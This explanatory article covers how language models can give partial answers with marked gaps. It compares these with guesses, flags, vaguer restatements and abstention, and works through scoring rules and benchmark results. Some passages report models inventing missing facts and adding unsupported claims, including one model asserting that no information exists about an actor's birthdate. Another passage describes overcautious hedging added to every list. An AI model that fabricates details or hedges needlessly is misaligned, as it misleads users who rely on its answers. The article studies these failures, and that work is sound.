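# Partial answers with marked gaps instead of complete but doubtful ones

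## What a partial answer with marked gaps is

A partial answer with marked gaps is a reply in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gives the parts of an answer that it probably has right and marks where it has left something out. It might write "[year not known]" in place of a date, for example. Language models write equally fluent text whether or not the facts are correct, so a wrong detail tends to look just like the correct ones around it. Most research on this problem treats an answer as a single unit that the model either gives or withholds. A smaller body of work, which includes marked gaps, looks at what to do when only part of the answer is in doubt.

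When a user asks who Marie Curie was, a model might write, "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." Only the year is wrong. Curie won her physics prize in 1903, but 1901 is an easy mistake to make because the first Nobel Prizes were awarded that year. If the model doubts only the year, meaning that it estimates a low chance of the year being right, it has six options.

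| Output | What the model writes | What the reader learns about the year |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. | A wrong date, with no reason to suspect it |
| Flagged guess | …who won the Nobel Prize in 1901 [year uncertain]. | A wrong date, and a reason to check it |
| Less specific restatement | …who won the Nobel Prize in the early 1900s. | A correct but rough date |
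| Marked gap | …who won the Nobel Prize in [year not known]. | That a year belongs here and the model has not given it |
| Silent omission | …who won the Nobel Prize. | Nothing, including that anything is missing |
| Abstention | I can't answer that. | Nothing, and nothing about Curie either |

A guess includes the doubtful detail without marking it. A flag, which can be a highlight, label or hedge, shows the detail and marks it as doubtful. This helps a careful reader, but the wrong year, 1901, is still on the page, and someone copying dates into a form will copy it whether or not it is flagged. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small test of how models handle questions they can only partly answer, likewise grades "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" as a claim despite the hedge.

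The less specific restatement replaces the claim with a vaguer one that is more likely to be true. It reads naturally, so it hides the doubt, because a writer who knew the exact year but didn't think it mattered could have written the same words.

An answer that marks its gap and one that silently omits the date give the same facts about Curie, but only the first shows that something is missing. The silent omission does little harm in a one-line description, where nobody expects a date, but it would be evasive if the user had asked when she won. It can do much more harm when a decision depends on the missing information. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) contains 72 office tasks in which access rules usually hide some relevant document from the software. In one task, the visible memos support going ahead cautiously with a business deal, but a hidden annex on an uninsured liability would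 stop it. Tallam ran two simple hand-written programs that answer from the visible documents, one of which also reports what is missing. Both scored 0.583 for correctness on the due-diligence tasks. But on every task where evidence was missing, the silent program gave an answer that looked complete and had no correct gap report, while the reporting program never did this. The comparison illustrates how much reporting a gap can matter even when correctness is the same. However, the rates follow from how Tallam built the programs, so they are not evidence about real models, and the gaps come from access rules instead of doubt.

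Abstention means declining to answer the whole question. *Know Your Limits* (2025), a research survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, scores each response from 0 (the system gives the answer) to 1 (it withholds the answer entirely). The score depends on three other numbers between 0 and 1: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the question and response fit human values. The system abstains if any of the three is 0 and answers if all are 1. In other cases, the designer picks a rule for combining them, such as a weighted average, and the survey calls the result "partial abstention".

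That isn't a partial answer, though it sounds like one. A score of 0.25 for the Curie sentence would apply to the whole sentence and wouldn't single out the year. The survey's example of partial abstention, "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be…", is a flagged guess.

Other researchers classify these answers differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models hold back when they should, counts a reply as abstention even if it answers some aspects of the prompt and leaves others. Its grader, a language model, gives each reply a single yes or no, so "I don't know" and a mostly complete answer with one marked gap can get the same label. Mohammadi grades each part of a question separately but accepts silence, deferral and "I don't know" alike, which groups silent omissions with marked gaps. Anyone comparing results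 across these papers first has to check which outputs each one groups together.

### Claims, confidence and what reaches the reader

A span is a continuous stretch of the output, from one word to several sentences or lines of code. In the Curie sentence, the doubtful span is "1901", or "in 1901" if the gap includes the preposition.

A claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false on its own. The Curie sentence makes four: that she was Polish, that she was a physicist, that she won a Nobel Prize, and that she won it in 1901. Claims don't correspond exactly to spans. The word "1901" is neither true nor false alone, and the claim it belongs to draws on words from the whole sentence. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026), which proposes replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones, discusses a sentence about the aviator Amelia Earhart that also combines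 several claims. A model may have high confidence in her profession and birth year but low confidence in the exact date.

Confidence is a numerical estimate of how likely a span or claim is to be correct. The model might give 98% to "Polish", 99% to both "physicist" and "won a Nobel Prize", and 55% to the year.

Calibration is how well such numbers match the facts. Of all the claims a well-calibrated model gives 80%, 80% are right. One sentence about Curie can't show whether a model is calibrated, because the year is either right or wrong. Checking calibration takes many claims with known answers. According to Wen and colleagues, the confidence that models state in words tends to be too high, which is a problem for any scheme that leaves gaps only where the number is low.

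Risk is the share of delivered content that is wrong, and coverage is the share of the original content that the model delivers. Counted by claims, the answer with the guess about Curie has a risk of 25% (one wrong out of four) and a coverage of 100%. Replacing the guess with a gap lowers risk to zero and coverage to 75%. If a system delivers only claims above some confidence threshold, raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk as long as the low-confidence claims are wrong more often.

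Risk and coverage don't measure what the reader can see. A flagged guess scores the same as an unflagged one, and a silent omission scores the same as a marked gap. Less specific restatements are also hard to count, because "in the early 1900s" counts as a whole claim but gives less information than an exact year would. Goren and colleagues get around this by weighting each claim by how far it narrows down the possibilities.

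### Why one decision for the whole answer fails

For a question with a single right answer, a simple scheme works. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company sorts replies to such questions into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, and there isn't much else a reply could be. A biography of Curie is another matter. Say it contains 20 claims, each 95% likely to be right, and that the errors are independent of one another. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

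0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So the biography has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, although on average 19 of its 20 claims are correct. If a system can only deliver or withhold the whole text, delivering it usually means including a mistake, and withholding it means losing about 19 correct claims to avoid one wrong one. For the whole biography to have a 95% chance of being free of errors, each claim would need about a 99.7% chance of being correct.

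The 36% figure depends on a weak assumption, that the errors are independent. If errors tend to cluster, as they would when the model mixes up Curie with someone else, the chance of an error-free answer is above 36%. If the 20 claims are always all right or all wrong, the chance is 95%, and one decision for the whole text would be enough. Most long answers presumably fall between these two cases.

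The 95% is illustrative, and current models often do better. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), other models checked ChatGPT's answers and found no errors in 93.9% of them when it could search the web and 88.0% when it couldn't. The report adds that error rates are far lower per claim than per response, because most responses contain many claims. Error rates have fallen since. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on that year's August release, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol had a factual error rate roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of deliberately hard prompts.

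But more accurate claims don't necessarily lead to error-free answers, because models can also make more claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5System Card* (2026) reports that, in conversations where users had complained of factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, yet its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that the newer model makes more claims per response. If the error rate in the Curie biography were halved to 2.5% and its length doubled to 40 claims, the chance of an error-free text would still be 36%.

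### Why the gap is there

If the bracket is empty, the reader has to work out why the year is missing, and what to do next depends on the reason. The simplest reason is that the model doesn't know. If it writes "[I don't know the year]", the reader can look the year up in an encyclopedia. The wording "[year not known]" is worse because someone could take it to mean that historians never settled the date. Some questions do have no known answer, and Kirichenko and colleagues put them in a separate category because no added detail would make them answerable.

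A model working from supplied documents may also find that they don't contain the answer. Mohammadi gives the example of a student who asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the course requires and whether a certain grade average is enough, when the reference material covers only the first two. The assistant can accurately write "[The material I have doesn't cover grade averages]", so the student knows to ring the admissions office. "I don't know" would be slightly inaccurate, since the model may well have a plausible figure from training.

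Or the missing piece is with the user. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a dog owner with a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram who asks how much to give and doesn't mention the dog's weight. No reference book will help. A good reply keeps what it can, the rule of 5 mg times her weight in kilograms, and asks for the weight in the gap. Sometimes the unclear part is what the user wants, which both *AbstentionBench* and *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) treat separately from a missing detail of the situation. Curie won a second Nobel Prize, in chemistry, in 1911, so "When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize?" has two right answers until the user picks a prize. (Giving both years beats any gap in this case.)

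Models have been poor at telling these situations apart. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 650 questions where a document was missing, the query was ambiguous or the problem was too hard for the model. The remedies are, respectively, to search, to ask the user a question and to reason step by step for longer. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose the right remedy in 55% of cases. The models were strongly inclined to treat the query as the problem. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous queries but only 20% of the cases where limited ability was the problem; for Llama-3-70B the figures were 97% and 2%. For example, when a user asks clearly for the best yoga class in New York and the search returns a page about London, a model may ask whether the user meant London. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.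 The mistake matters for marked gaps because a gap marked with the wrong reason leads the reader to try the wrong remedy.

Wen and colleagues also include withholding information for reasons of safety, privacy and other values. These reasons are unrelated to doubt, so the gaps they leave need their own wording, or readers will think the answerer didn't know.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a reply hits a length limit and breaks off at "who won the Nobel Prize in". This is a partial answer, and its gap is marked in a weak sense, because the unfinished sentence shows where text is missing. But the mark is accidental, and the reader can't tell from it why the reply stopped or whether only a year is missing or another page. A cut that falls at a full stop is worse. If the admissions assistant covers the degree and the English test and then stops at the end of a sentence, the student gets a silent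 omission, whatever made the reply stop. Adding the line "[answer cut off here]" would mark the gap in either reply.

Lists are harder to classify because a list implies that it is complete, even if the text doesn't say so. If a model is asked which Nobel Prizes Curie won and answers "Physics, 1903", it has written nothing false, but most readers will conclude that she won only one. If the model had the chemistry prize in its draft and dropped it because it was doubtful, "[one further prize left out, details uncertain]" is a marked gap. If it had no second prize to list and merely can't rule one out, it has removed nothing, so "there may be others" is better described as a flag on the implied claim that the list is complete.

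Tallam scores that unwritten claim separately from the correctness of the answer, and counts it as an error to treat either an incomplete view as complete or a complete view as incomplete. Checking for the second, over-cautious error matters because "there may be others" is easy to write, and if a model adds it to every list, readers can't tell which lists are incomplete. Risk and coverage don't show that a prize is missing. The one prize on the list is correct, so risk is zero, and coverage measures how much of the model's own draft reached the reader, so a prize that was never in the draft can't lower it.

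## When a gap is better than a guess

Whether a model should guess at Curie's year depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much worse a wrong year would be than no year. OpenAI's 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* turns this into a scoring rule for tests. The tester picks a confidence target t, between 0 and 1, and states it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

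p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) and cancelling terms leaves p − t, so answering beats silence exactly when p is above t. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 and 0.9 means 9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle one, but its own formula gives 3.)

A target of 0 is ordinary exam marking, where a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so a guess can only help. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the OpenAI paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on plain accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors.

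The rule can be scaled in two other ways that keep the same threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − t for a right answer and takes away t for a wrong one, so at a target of 0.85 the model can gain 0.15 or lose 0.85. Kalai and colleagues prefer to reward abstaining, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. If abstaining earns 75% credit, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

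### One decision per span

OpenAI's rule is for questions with a single answer. For something like a biography, the paper suggests that a response with any falsehood could count as an error, though it adds that it would be natural to consider how many errors there are. If any falsehood counts as an error, the Curie sentence has at most a 55% chance of being right, because the year has a 55% chance. With a target of 0.75, the model should therefore withhold the whole sentence and score 0.

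We can now score each claim separately, with the same penalty of 3 for an error. "Polish", at 98%, has an expected score of 0.98 − 0.02 × 3 = 0.92. "Physicist" and "won a Nobel Prize", at 99%, get 0.96 each. The year, at 55%, gets 0.55 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.80. The full answer therefore has an expected score of 2.04, and replacing the year with a gap raises it to 2.84. With a target of 0.5, the penalty is only 1, so the year's expected score is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 and the model should include it.

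Adding up points like this assumes that each error does harm independently of the others. That is reasonable for a biography but not for a program that won't run if any line is wrong.

Whether a gap is better than a guess also depends on the number of possible answers. If a detail is yes or no, the likelier option always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a gap can't be better unless the penalty for an error is larger than the reward for a right answer. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, proves a version of this for learning from examples: with two possible labels, abstaining brings no gain at any target up to 0.5. If the detail is a year, there are many possible answers, and a model's best guess might have only a 10% chance of being right. A gap would then be better even if the penalty for an error were mild.

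### Adding the option of a flag

So far the model can only state the year or leave it out. *R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) shows how to add flags. Its system suggests code and highlights the parts that the programmer will probably need to change. It scores suggestions with a utility function, a formula for how useful a suggestion would be to someone who wants to write a particular piece of code. The formula works token by token, where a token is a word, symbol or fragment of a word.

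In the basic version, a plain token earns 1 if it matches what the programmer wants and loses 1 if she has to delete it. A flagged token earns a smaller amount, a, because she has to spend time checking it. If it is wrong it loses b, which is also less than 1, because the warning makes the mistake easier to fix. An empty suggestion scores 0. Johnson and colleagues flag doubtful code in one task and cut it off in another, but the shared zero makes it possible to compare all three options on one scale. If the token has probability p of being right, the expected values are:

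- stated plainly: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- flagged: a × p − b × (1 − p)
- left out: 0

Flagging a span is better than leaving it out when p is above b/(a + b). Stating it plainly is better than flagging it when p is above (1 − b)/(2 − a − b). Johnson and colleagues' worked example uses a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, so a flagged token is worth p − 0.3. The model should then state the span plainly above 70% confidence, flag it between 30% and 70%, and leave it out below 30%. Curie's year, at 55%, is worth 0.10 stated plainly, 0.25 flagged and 0 left out, so the model should flag it.

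These figures are illustrative and don't come from measurements of programmers. If b were larger than a, no level of confidence would justify a flag, and the choice would again be between stating and omitting, with a threshold of 50%.

Now suppose that a wrong plain guess loses 9 points instead of 1. Stating the year plainly is then worth 10p − 9, which is −3.5 at 55%. Whether the model should leave many more gaps depends on whether the penalty for a wrong flagged guess rises too. In the table, a right flagged guess always earns 0.7.

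| Loss from a wrong plain guess | Loss from a wrong flagged guess | Leave out | Flag | State plainly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | below 30% | 30% to 70% | above 70% |
| 9 | 0.3 | below 30% | 30% to 97% | above 97% |
| 9 | 2.7 | below 79% | 79% to 95% | above 95% |
| 9 | 9 | below 90% | never | above 90% |

In the second row, the flag still protects the reader almost completely, so the model should flag nearly everything and leave out no more than before. In the third row, a flagged error has also become nine times as harmful, so the model should leave a gap for Curie's year. In the last row, the flag gives no protection, and the thresholds are the same as in OpenAI's rule with a target of 0.9. Whether a gap is better than a flag therefore depends on how much harm a wrong guess does after the reader has seen the warning, not on high stakes alone.

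### What the formulas leave out

Both formulas give an omission zero points, however long the marked gap takes to fill. An older form of the rule, which Jiang traces to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, includes a penalty for abstaining. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, uses this form: if the penalty is 1 for an error and λ for abstaining, the model should abstain when its best answer has a probability of 1 − λ or less. Suppose a wrong year in a school essay takes ten minutes to correct and a missing one takes one minute to look up. Then λ is 0.1, and the model should give the year only if its probability is above 90%. If the student is on a train with no signal and filling the gap would take five minutes, the threshold falls to 50%.

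Finding the problem also takes effort. In a fuller version of their utility function, Johnson and colleagues add a fixed penalty each time the programmer has to start an edit, whatever its size, because finding the place may be harder than making the change. A marked gap removes most of that search, and the basic formula doesn't include this advantage over a silent omission. Under the fixed penalty, one gap around a doubtful clause also scores better than five gaps inside it.

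The values for flagged guesses are based on the assumption that users will double-check flagged code. A programmer can often do this by running the code, and a student can check a year in an encyclopedia. But a dog owner with no access to a vet has little way to check "5 mg per kilogram [dose uncertain]". She can use the figure and risk nearly the full harm of an error, or ignore it, in which case a gap would have been clearer.

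When the question asks for the doubtful detail, the three reliable claims about Curie lose most of their value. If someone asks "When did she win?", answering "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in [year not known]" is little more than a wordy abstention. This alone doesn't make guessing more attractive, because when a detail is central, a right answer usually helps more and a wrong one does more harm. If both effects double, the level of confidence needed to justify a guess stays the same.

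Later text can also depend on the guess. If the next sentence gives Curie's age when she won, the age is right only if the year is, so marking a gap for the year alone would still leave the age in doubt. Johnson and colleagues found this problem in code when they flagged tokens by their individual probabilities. A token can be very likely given the ones before it even though it depends on an earlier, unlikely one.

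A wrong guess does more damage if it causes errors in claims that the model would otherwise get right. Suppose the next sentence should name the two people who shared the prize, Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. If the model leaves a gap for the year, it names both correctly and scores 2 points. If it guesses the year correctly, it scores 3. If it guesses the wrong year, it also names the wrong winners and loses 3 points, 1 for each error. The expected score of guessing is then 6p − 3, which exceeds 2 only when p is above 83%. Without the extra sentence, the threshold was 50%.

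### The case for marked gaps

The argument for marked gaps depends on four premises, each of which is false in some cases: errors do more harm than gaps, the model can identify which parts of its answer are doubtful, readers understand the gaps, and the rest of the answer is useful.

In a pub quiz, a wrong answer is no worse than a blank, and someone collecting names for a café can throw the bad ones away. The harm from factual errors varies a lot too. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with an invented capacity for a lift. They also point out that OpenAI's guidance only ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking fits any confidence threshold for answering between 0 and 1. Users rarely state a threshold either, so the model usually has to work out the stakes from context.

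The claim that a gap is better than a guess has to be argued for each use. It is most convincing where mistakes are hard to notice. A gap inconveniences the reader immediately, but she can see it and decide what to do. A wrong year in a family history may get copied for decades.

The second premise, that the model can locate its doubt, has the most evidence against it. Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them how much credit abstaining would earn. The models abstained more as the credit rose. But at credit levels equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering. Newer models have since replaced these four, but the result shows that being told the rule isn't enough. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* makes the same point, that the rule gives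 a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that its confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in claims that are right only 70% of the time, then at a penalty of 9 each claim loses 2 points on average, instead of breaking even as the model's confidence implies.

Models sometimes detect that a question lacks a necessary fact but answer it anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that this happened often in two models that reason at length before answering. According to the paper, continuing to reason after detecting the gap can lead a model to invent the missing assumptions.

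A more theoretical difficulty is that some doubt has no clear location. Jiang compares learners that may abstain with learners that must always answer. If every number above some unknown cut-off is a "yes", examples on both sides narrow the doubt to the stretch between them, and a learner that abstains there avoids most of the extra loss from heavily penalised errors. But if the "yes" answers lie in a short interval that could be anywhere on the line, there is no such stretch. Given enough examples, abstaining then reduces the expected loss by no more than a constant factor, however heavily errors are penalised. One-off facts in a biography are probably more like the interval, since getting the neighbouring facts right is little evidence that a particular date is right.

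*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues from experiments that models' confidence does affect whether they abstain. In one phase, the researchers gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and told them to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. The wording they used for GPT-4o and two other models had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. So a model that seems unable to abstain may be responding badly to the prompt. Overconfidence is also less serious if it is consistent. If a model's answers are reliably right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, a designer can set a higher threshold. But no threshold helps if the model is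 just as confident in its wrong claims as in its right ones.

Even if the model puts the gap in the right place, the reader still has to understand it. The main argument for this premise is that an unexplained gap can mislead. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as lying by omission. In one of its examples, an assistant that may use only metric units is asked for the distance to the sun in miles. It should say that it can't answer in miles and then give about 150 million kilometres. Giving only the kilometres counts as misleading, although the figure is correct. The restriction has nothing to do with doubt, but a reader who gets no explanation has the same trouble seeing what the assistant left out and why.

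Marking a gap can still fail to prevent an error. A reader who sees "[year not known]" may fill in a year from memory, and a person can write 1901 by mistake as easily as a model can. The formulas don't account for this. If the reader is going to write down some year regardless, and her guess would be worse than the model's, giving the model's guess may do less harm.

The best-known objection to gaps is that a flagged guess always carries more information than a blank. Someone who reads "1901 [year uncertain]" can ignore the year and be no worse off than with a blank, or she can start a search from it. If the correct year is 1903, she will still be looking in the right decade. The scoring rules miss this benefit because they treat a near miss and a wild guess alike.

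I think the objection is right for a perfectly careful reader with time to spare. But real readers have to spend effort checking and deleting guesses. In Johnson and colleagues' example, that effort gives flagged tokens below 30% confidence a negative value, even though the example assumes that users check them. Some readers also ignore the flag and use the guess. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research on automation bias, people's tendency to miss errors in the output of automated systems.

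A few such readers are enough to change the answer. In the second row of the table, where the penalty for a plain error is 9 and flags work well, a flagged year at 55% confidence is worth 0.25 to a reader who heeds the flag and −3.5, the same as a plain guess, to one who treats it as fact. The average falls below zero once more than one reader in 15 ignores the flag. When the penalty is 1, even a reader who ignores the flag gains 0.10 on average, so the flagged guess beats the gap however careless the readers are. The objection is therefore strong for low-stakes text and for specialists who check their sources, but weak when people copy a high-stakes detail without thinking.

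The last premise, that the rest of the answer is useful, can fail because models are often least reliable on the details that people most need to ask about. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times. A model that leaves gaps wherever it is unsure may therefore give the user the facts she already knew and omit the one she needed.

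Code is a better case for partial answers. Johnson and colleagues note that the overall flow of a program and its routine calls to existing libraries are easier to predict than its handling of unusual cases. The predictable parts still take time to type, so a suggestion can save work even if the programmer has to write the hard part herself. They also cite a study suggesting that programmers would benefit from holes they could fill in. The admissions question is similar, because the student can use the answers about her degree and her English test without the one about her grades.

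But the rest of the answer has to be reliable as well as useful. Mohammadi found that once models were told to stay within the supplied material, their main remaining failure shifted from filling the gap to answering the covered parts and adding a claim the material didn't support. A marked gap could make this worse, since a reader who sees the assistant admit it can't answer about grades may reasonably assume that it checked everything else.

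Sometimes an answer is useful enough without its doubtful part that the gap doesn't need a mark. Goren and colleagues use a well-known mistake by Bard, Google's former chatbot, which credited the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The doubtful part was "first". Without it, the sentence becomes "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets", which is true and still worth knowing. A bracket in place of "first" would only puzzle the reader.

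## Leaving a detail out or stating it less precisely

A marked gap discards any partial information the model has about the missing detail. For example, a model might assign only a 55% probability to 1901 as the year of Curie's prize, but nearly 100% to the early 1900s. A less specific answer would keep that information. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) built a test for short questions around this idea in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*. It counts an answer as accurate if it matches any of several acceptable answers, from the most precise to the vaguest, and gives a separate informativeness score that is lower for vaguer matches. Later methods apply the same idea to the individual claims in a long answer, where making a claim less specific is a direct alternative to marking a gap.

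### From a doubtful claim to a ladder of vaguer ones

The best-tested method is Selective Abstraction, which Goren and colleagues propose. The model first writes an ordinary answer and then edits it in five steps:

1. It splits the answer into claims, each with one subject and one fact.
2. It gives every claim a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a ladder of vaguer versions and scores those too. Each version must follow from the one above it, and the bottom rung is to leave the claim out.
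4. It keeps the most specific version that scores above the threshold.
5. It rebuilds the text from the versions it has kept.

For Curie's year, the ladder might look like this, with invented confidence scores:

| Version of the claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Curie won the Nobel Prize in 1901 | 55% |
| …between 1901 and 1905 | 80% |
| …between 1901 and 1910 | 93% |
| …in the 20th century | 98% |
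| (nothing) | – |

At a 90% threshold, the answer gives the decade. At 95% it gives only the century, and at 99% it omits the date. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps from real ladders by hand and found that 96% were less specific than the step before and followed from it.

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) produce answers at different levels of precision without asking the model how confident it is. They put each question to Llama 3 8B, a small model, 100 times and group the answers that mean the same thing. The most common answer is the most precise level. For the less precise levels, they add similar answers to the group, and GPT-4o writes a claim that covers everything in the group and nothing outside it. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, for example, 2019 joins the group before 2016 does, even if the model gave 2016 more often. They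 then use questions with known answers to work out how many of the 100 answers a claim has to cover to reach a chosen accuracy, which comes with a statistical guarantee.

### How vaguer claims compare with deleted ones

To compare the two, Goren and colleagues measure the information in each claim by how far it narrows down the people or things it could describe. Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists 12,352,844 people, and 20,313 of them were born in London. The information in "born in London" is therefore

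1 − log(20,313)/log(12,352,844) ≈ 0.39

The claim "born in England" fits 135,340 people and has an information score of 0.28, while "is a person" fits everyone and scores 0. Changing "born in London" to "born in England" keeps about 70% of the claim's information, and deleting the claim keeps none. Coverage is the share of the original answer's information that remains after editing.

The tests of Selective Abstraction covered five models, from GPT-5.2 down to the small Qwen3-4B, and used 183 requests for biographies and 76 open-ended questions about other subjects. A fact-checking program looked for support for each claim in Wikipedia. The area under the curve of risk against coverage summarises the trade-off between the two, and a smaller area is better. Selective Abstraction had a smaller area than deletion for every model on both sets of prompts. It reduced the area by an average of 21%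 on the biographies and 13% on the other questions. The largest reduction, 35.61%, was for GPT-5.2's biographies.

Selective Abstraction also beat six other baselines on average. For example, asking the model to revise its whole answer left 11 percentage points more errors in the biographies at the same coverage. The closest baseline gave the model one doubtful claim at a time and asked it to remove or soften whatever it wasn't sure of, with no ladder. Selective Abstraction's area was only 7% to 8% smaller than that baseline's, so most of the benefit over deletion seems to come from softening claims one by one. However, the editing raised the average time per biography from 109 seconds to 281 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

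The comparison favours vagueness in one respect, because every claim counts equally towards risk, however little it tells the reader. Suppose an answer has ten claims, two of them wrong, and the system catches one of the two. Deleting it leaves one error in nine claims, or 11%. Replacing it with a vague but true claim leaves one in ten, or 10%, even if the replacement is worthless. One of the edited biographies, of the film director George Cukor, ends with such a claim, that he "was an older adult" at the end of his life.

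The deletion baseline also removes claims without marking the gaps. Marking them would leave risk and coverage the same, so the experiment can't show whether readers are better off with "[year not known]" or "in the early 1900s".

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller advantage over deletion. Its method is meant for agents, systems that use a language model to search, run tools and pass results on to other software. For each claim, the system keeps the original, replaces it with a single vaguer version or leaves it out, depending on how well the available evidence supports each version. A supported claim earns 1 point, a supported vaguer version 0.6 and an omission 0, while any unsupported statement loses 1. The main test used 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 made in answer to 2,280 prompts. The counts in the table are rounded, and those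 for vaguer claims were calculated from the published totals and weights.

| Method | Kept as written | Made vaguer | Left out | Points per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 0 | 0 | 0.846 |
| Deletion only | 10,820 | 0 | 880 | 0.902 |
| Vaguer versions, preset thresholds | 8,840 | 2,110 | 760 | 0.852 |
| Vaguer versions, tuned thresholds | 10,820 | 260 | 620 | 0.913 |
| Perfect knowledge of the evidence | 10,800 | 250 | 650 | 0.936 |

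With tuned thresholds, making claims vaguer scores 0.011 points per claim more than deleting them. Both methods keep about the same number of claims as written, so the difference comes almost entirely from about 260 claims that one method makes vaguer and the other deletes. If both methods keep the same claims, about 17 of the 260 vaguer versions are unsupported. Making these claims vaguer is still better than deleting them when the penalty for an error is 1 point, but with a 9-point penalty, the 17 errors would roughly cancel out the points gained from the other vaguer versions.

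The preset thresholds did worse than deletion. They made about 2,110 claims vaguer, and the evidence supported most of those as they stood.

The bottom row of the table is an upper limit, since no real system knows exactly what the evidence supports. GPT-5.4 made about 900 unsupported claims, and only 250 of them had a vaguer version that the evidence supported. For the other 650, or 72%, the best choice was to leave the claim out. Testing more levels of vagueness would probably yield supported versions of more claims, but on these figures vaguer claims can't replace most gaps.

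### Details with no useful vaguer version

Being less precise works best for details that fit inside broader ones, such as a day within a year or a city within a country. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked four models when and where famous people were born and died. Ministral 3 3B, one of the smaller models, got 38% of the dates right. Reducing its dates to just the year raised that to 75%, so more than half of its wrong dates had the right year.

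Even with dates, a less precise answer helps only if the error is in the fine detail. Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the four models, gave 1898 as the chemist Harold Urey's birth year in all 20 sampled answers. He was born in 1893. After Ellinger and Groh trained the model to be only as precise as its answers were consistent, it dropped the day and month but still gave the wrong year.

Other details are not useful when stated less precisely. If the owner of the sick dog reads "a few milligrams per kilogram", she still can't measure out a dose, and she may be tempted to pick a number. A programmer who needs a time limit in seconds can't pass "a short time" to a function. A lawyer can't look up "an appeal court ruling from the 1980s". If the model invented the case, the vaguer version is also false, and it is harder to disprove because it gives the lawyer no case name to search for.

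A model trained to make claims vaguer may do so even when the result tells the reader almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 3,770 examples to rewrite claims to a requested level of confidence. On claims from biographies, a kind of text not in those examples, it followed the requested level better than the original model did, and its claims became more accurate as the level rose. It also correctly kept the date of the founding of the United States at every level shown. But at the "confident" level, it changed a cricketer's 10 one-day internationals to "a positive integer" and a footballer's birthday to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

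Worse, it replaced the birth date of the actor Tim Whitnall with "there is no available information about Tim Whitnall's birthdate". That is a new and probably false claim about the world. Marking the gap honestly would have meant saying only that the model didn't know the date.

Accuracy scores don't penalize uninformative answers. The grading instructions that Jiang and colleagues used accept "Somebody wrote it" as a correct answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. Their rewritten answers scored higher than GPT-4o's published 38.2% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but the scores aren't comparable because GPT-4o's was graded more strictly. Ellinger and Groh tested the problem directly by comparing generic answers, such as "an author", with the answers of four models. They ranked answers by correctness first and precision second, and the generic answers won more often than they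 lost against each model, both before and after training.

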